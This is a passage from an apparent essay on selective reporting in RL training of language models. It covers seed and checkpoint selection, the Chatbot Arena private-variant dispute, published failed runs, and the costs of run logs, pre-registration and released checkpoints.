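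Pass@256 is noisy when it is calculated from exactly 256 answers per problem. With the headline seed, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO missed, but it gave only 12 correct answers to those eight problems in total. GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO missed, with six correct answers in total. If each answer has a one in 256 chance of being correct, a set of 256 answers will include at least one correct answer 63% of the time. Resampling answers from the same two checkpoints could therefore change the lead by several problems.

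Li and colleagues report a much larger gain. Their headline AdaC-GRPO run was the best of three. It solved 58.6% of 768 test puzzles, only four or five more puzzles than the other two runs, which solved 58.1% and 57.9%. The GRPO run in the main results was also the best of three, with 42.7% against 41.9% and 40.9%.

Reporting the best run of each method did not exaggerate the gain over GRPO. The headline runs of AdaC-GRPO and GRPO differ by 15.9 points, and their three-run averages differ by 16.4, about 29 standard errors. Li and colleagues cite the small spread between runs as evidence that their result is "not a cherry-picked outcome". The spread shows that the choice of run hardly mattered in this comparison, though not how they made it. The lead over DAPO, the best rival method, is less secure because DAPO had only one run and the lead falls from 4.6 to 4.2 points if AdaC-GRPO's average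 replaces its headline score.

Neither paper is evidence that its authors chose a favourable seed. If a team runs three seeds and picks the headline run in advance, that run will be the best of the three one time in three, and the chance of this happening in two given papers is one in nine. Cao and colleagues' headline seed was 42, a common default in machine-learning code, which makes a search for a lucky seed less likely.

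An audit of many papers could detect whether teams tend to headline their best run. If half of all teams headlined the best of three runs and the rest chose the headline run in advance, it would be the best run in two-thirds of papers. That share would be one-third if every team chose in advance, and an audit of roughly 16 papers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the audit could include only papers that publish every repeat, so it would miss teams that hide their weaker runs.

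Selection can also occur without anyone choosing a seed. A project often begins with one run, and the team continues only if the result looks promising. The first run has then passed a filter, while the repeats have not. Leaving out the headline run gives an estimate free of this bias:

| Gain over GRPO | Headline run | Average of the two repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-GRPO, AIME pass@1 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
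| Cue-GRPO, AIME pass@256 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| AdaC-GRPO, Sudoku | 15.9 | 16.6 |

The Sudoku gain does not depend on the first run, but without it the pass@256 gain shrinks by more than a third and the pass@1 gain disappears. The new estimates are also rough, since they come from only two repeats, but there is no reason to expect them to be too high.

### An accidental repeat

Cao and colleagues also trained new models for their ablations, including a second GRPO model with the same seed, settings and test problems as the first. At pass@128, the first model scored 41.7 and the second 37.8. The 3.9-point gap therefore comes from noise in training, testing or both.

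Cue-GRPO groups correct answers by signs of particular methods, such as a square root or the words "Case 1". To test whether this grouping matters, the researchers ran an ablation with random groups. Cue-GRPO scored 43.3 and the random version 40.0, a difference of three problems out of 90. The paper describes the result as consistent with a benefit from the meaningful groups, but retraining GRPO moved its score by more than this difference, so the result is also consistent with no benefit.

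The paper advises against comparing scores between its main table and its ablation table. That advice is sensible for ranking methods, but the comparison is useful for estimating noise. Baselines often appear in more than one experiment, so readers can look for similar comparisons in other papers.

### Choosing checkpoints, settings and metrics

A team that trains only once can still choose which checkpoint to report, and that choice can greatly change the reported gain. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs using REINFORCE and a pass-or-fail reward. In one 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to almost zero. A paper that reported only the best checkpoint would show a gain of 56 percentage points, even though the last checkpoint was worse than the starting model. Lin labels this a single-seed diagnostic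 run.

In the main experiments, training had ten stages of 20 steps, each starting where the previous one ended. With both REINFORCE and GRPO, the best checkpoint in a stage scored about 17 points higher than its last. Selection may account for some of that gap. If one test had a standard deviation of 9 points, picking the highest score from 20 equally good checkpoints would be enough to produce all of it. But noise cannot explain the fall from 81% to almost zero. Lin mostly compares methods by their scores at the end of the tenth stage, which avoids this selection bias.

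*DyJR* used no separate validation problems. It tested checkpoints every 80 steps on the same six mathematics benchmarks used for its results, and selected the one with the highest average. This could have inflated the scores, but the final checkpoint, at step 240, was the best for every method and every run in the main comparison, so deciding in advance to report the last checkpoint would have given the same numbers.

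Every run peaked at the end of training, so the models were probably still improving. After 240 steps, the new method averaged 34.1 and GRPO averaged 29.8, but the order could change with longer training.

Researchers can also use the test problems to choose settings. Li and colleagues compared six pairs of limits on the success rate of their training puzzles, and chose the limits partly from the results. They seem to have run this comparison on the final test, because the scores match whole numbers of test puzzles. For example, 0.304 is 21 of the 69 easiest 9×9 test puzzles. Training with the chosen limits raised the overall share of puzzles solved by about 1.2 points over the next-best pair. This choice therefore cannot explain a 16-point gain, but it could account for a noticeable part of the four-point lead over DAPO.

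*DyJR* chose several settings in pilot runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, then reused them on a 1.7-billion-parameter model without further tuning. On the smaller model, its method averaged 19.5, compared with 17.3 for GRPO. This is a fairer test of those settings than results on the model used to choose them, although each method had one run at the smaller size and the benchmarks were the same for both models.

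The choice of metric also allows selective reporting. Verma compared four ways to stabilise the training of one model. A method called COMBO had the highest validation accuracy after 40 steps. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes probability ratios for whole answers, reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. By that measure COMBO, which never completed the 100 steps, came fourth. Both rankings are legitimate, so a team that has not named its metric beforehand can truthfully call either method the best. Verma recommends naming the metric and the length of training before the runs begin, and reporting any extra metric for every method.

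### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Unpublished attempts are rarely visible, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models on the website Chatbot Arena and published scores for only some. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. With an illustrative standard error of 10 rating points, that is a false gain of about 20 points. But the variants were probably not equally good, so some of the winner's advantage would be real.

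The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's analysis. They said they invited every developer to submit models for testing, and that a developer who submits fewer models than a competitor has not been treated unfairly. They also saw no reason to publish scores for models the public cannot use.

The reply about access does not address the statistical problem, because selection inflates the scores of developers who use it even when all have equal access. New votes after release can correct that part of the bias if the published score relies on them, but they cannot correct for a variant fitted to the tastes of the site's voters. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that was not the model it released, and the released model later ranked far lower. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version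 was customised for human preference.

This case shows that one published score can come from a large search, and that outsiders may learn the size of that search only if the tests run on a platform the developer doesn't control. It does not measure selective reporting in RL research, because it concerns finished products, whose developers may have changed much more than the RL stage.

### Failures that teams have published

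Some teams report approaches that did not work. DeepSeek-AI's report on DeepSeek-R1 has a section on unsuccessful attempts, including one with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, and one with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations. The section explains the difficulties, such as judging whether an intermediate step is correct. This can save others from repeating an approach, but the section does not list failed runs of the approach that succeeded, which readers would need to judge its reliability.

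Lin gives an example of how much one failed run can matter. GRPO alone finished at an average of 20.7% over five seeds. Adding a rule that stops each stage early gave 17.0% over three seeds, with an interval of 0.0 to 28.1%. Two of the three seeds beat ordinary GRPO, and the third collapsed in the last stage. The lower end of the interval implies that the collapsed run scored about zero and the other two averaged about 25.5%. Without the collapsed run, early stopping would have had the best average in the paper.

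Lin also reports that CARE, a method the paper introduces, did not clearly help the 7-billion-parameter model. CARE scored 13.8% against 11.8% for plain REINFORCE, while GRPO scored 20.4% with CARE and 20.7% without it. CARE did help the 3-billion-parameter model, raising the average from 4.9% to 9.5% over five seeds. Reporting only the smaller model's results would have made CARE look more widely useful.

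The fullest disclosure among these sources is Verma's self-published book, which describes work on one or a few GPUs and keeps the failed runs in. One chapter follows six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software:

1. In the first run, the model's outputs lost almost all their variety within 30 steps and shrank to about four tokens.
2. The second run prevented this collapse with a different form of clipping and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the reward remained sparse and noisy.
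3. The third run was stable, but its reward declined.
4. The fourth produced the first steady learning signal, then overfitted to a small set of problems.
5. The fifth used about 280 problems and collapsed after roughly 20 steps.
6. The sixth stayed stable for 146 steps but stopped improving. Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for the model.

A report on the sixth run alone would have described a stable recipe and left out the five failed runs before it. The sequence is limited evidence about causes because several settings changed between runs. Verma says the second run was a bundle of fixes, not a controlled test.

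Verma also re-examines the book's earlier claims. The claim that a 4-bit number format matched the quality of a 16-bit one came from a single seed, and Verma retracted it when further seeds did not support it. Another claim, that full fine-tuning had harmed the model's reasoning mode, became stronger. Verma argues for marking retractions openly instead of editing the old numbers, so that readers can see which claims held up when checked. This is one person's account of small-scale work, and nobody has audited it for completeness.

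### What better disclosure would cost

Training with more seeds is the most direct remedy, but the compute required varies widely. The step times that Cao and colleagues report imply that one of their runs took about 11 hours on one GPU, and repeating every model in their ablation table once would take under 80 GPU-hours. One run took about 120 GPU-hours for Li and colleagues, 640 for *DyJR*, and about 11,000 for the 32-billion-parameter code model of Zheng and colleagues. Limited compute is a good reason to train a model as large as the last one only once, but a weak reason for runs as small as those of Cao and colleagues.

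Publishing a list of runs takes far fewer resources than doing more runs. A useful log would record the date, purpose, settings and result of every run the team started for the project, including those that crashed or that the team stopped early. Readers could then see how many attempts the team made before reporting its best score and estimate how far selection inflated it. They would need to interpret the count, because 20 runs spent finding a software bug are different from 20 attempts to get a high score. Unless software creates the log automatically, readers must also trust the team not to leave runs out.

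Verma's log records the model revision, software versions, seeds and a hash of the evaluation script. In one case, a result seemed not to reproduce because a software library had been updated. Without the version numbers, Verma could have mistaken the change for variation between seeds.

Pre-registration, or writing down the comparison, metric and stopping rule before training, needs almost no computation. It lets readers separate planned tests from later ones, as in Chaudhry's study of GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which added two of its three comparisons afterwards. It suits a final test better than the early stage of a project, when researchers do not yet know which settings work. Its main weakness is that a team can run unreported pilots first and register only the comparison it expects to win. Using new seeds for the registered test removes the effect of lucky seeds in the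 pilots, but not the bias from choosing a model or benchmark that favours the method.

Released checkpoints let others test a model with new problems, prompts and judges. Storage is rarely an obstacle. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 15 gigabytes, and the LoRA matrices that Cao and colleagues trained, with 40 million parameters, would take up about 80 megabytes per run in a 16-bit format. For large commercial models, secrecy and the risk of misuse are stronger objections. Releasing only the best checkpoint carries the selection bias into later tests. Huang and colleagues avoided this by releasing the summarisation models from every seed, including the two that failed.

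Saved answers are the easiest material for others to reanalyse. Cao and colleagues' AIME test produced 23,040 answers per model, each with at most 2,048 tokens, which is less than about 200 megabytes of uncompressed text. With the answers and their scores, another researcher could recompute pass@k for any k, run paired tests or try a better answer extractor without a GPU. Publishing the answers may expose copyrighted or private test questions and makes it easier to train future models on them. Encrypted files or access on request would reduce these risks, but fewer people would check the results.

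Readers cannot learn about unreported runs from saved answers and checkpoints. A complete log of runs and a fixed plan address that problem, but readers still need the saved answers to detect a weak baseline or a faulty scorer. For a small project, producing the log, the plan and the answers would take less computation than one extra training run.
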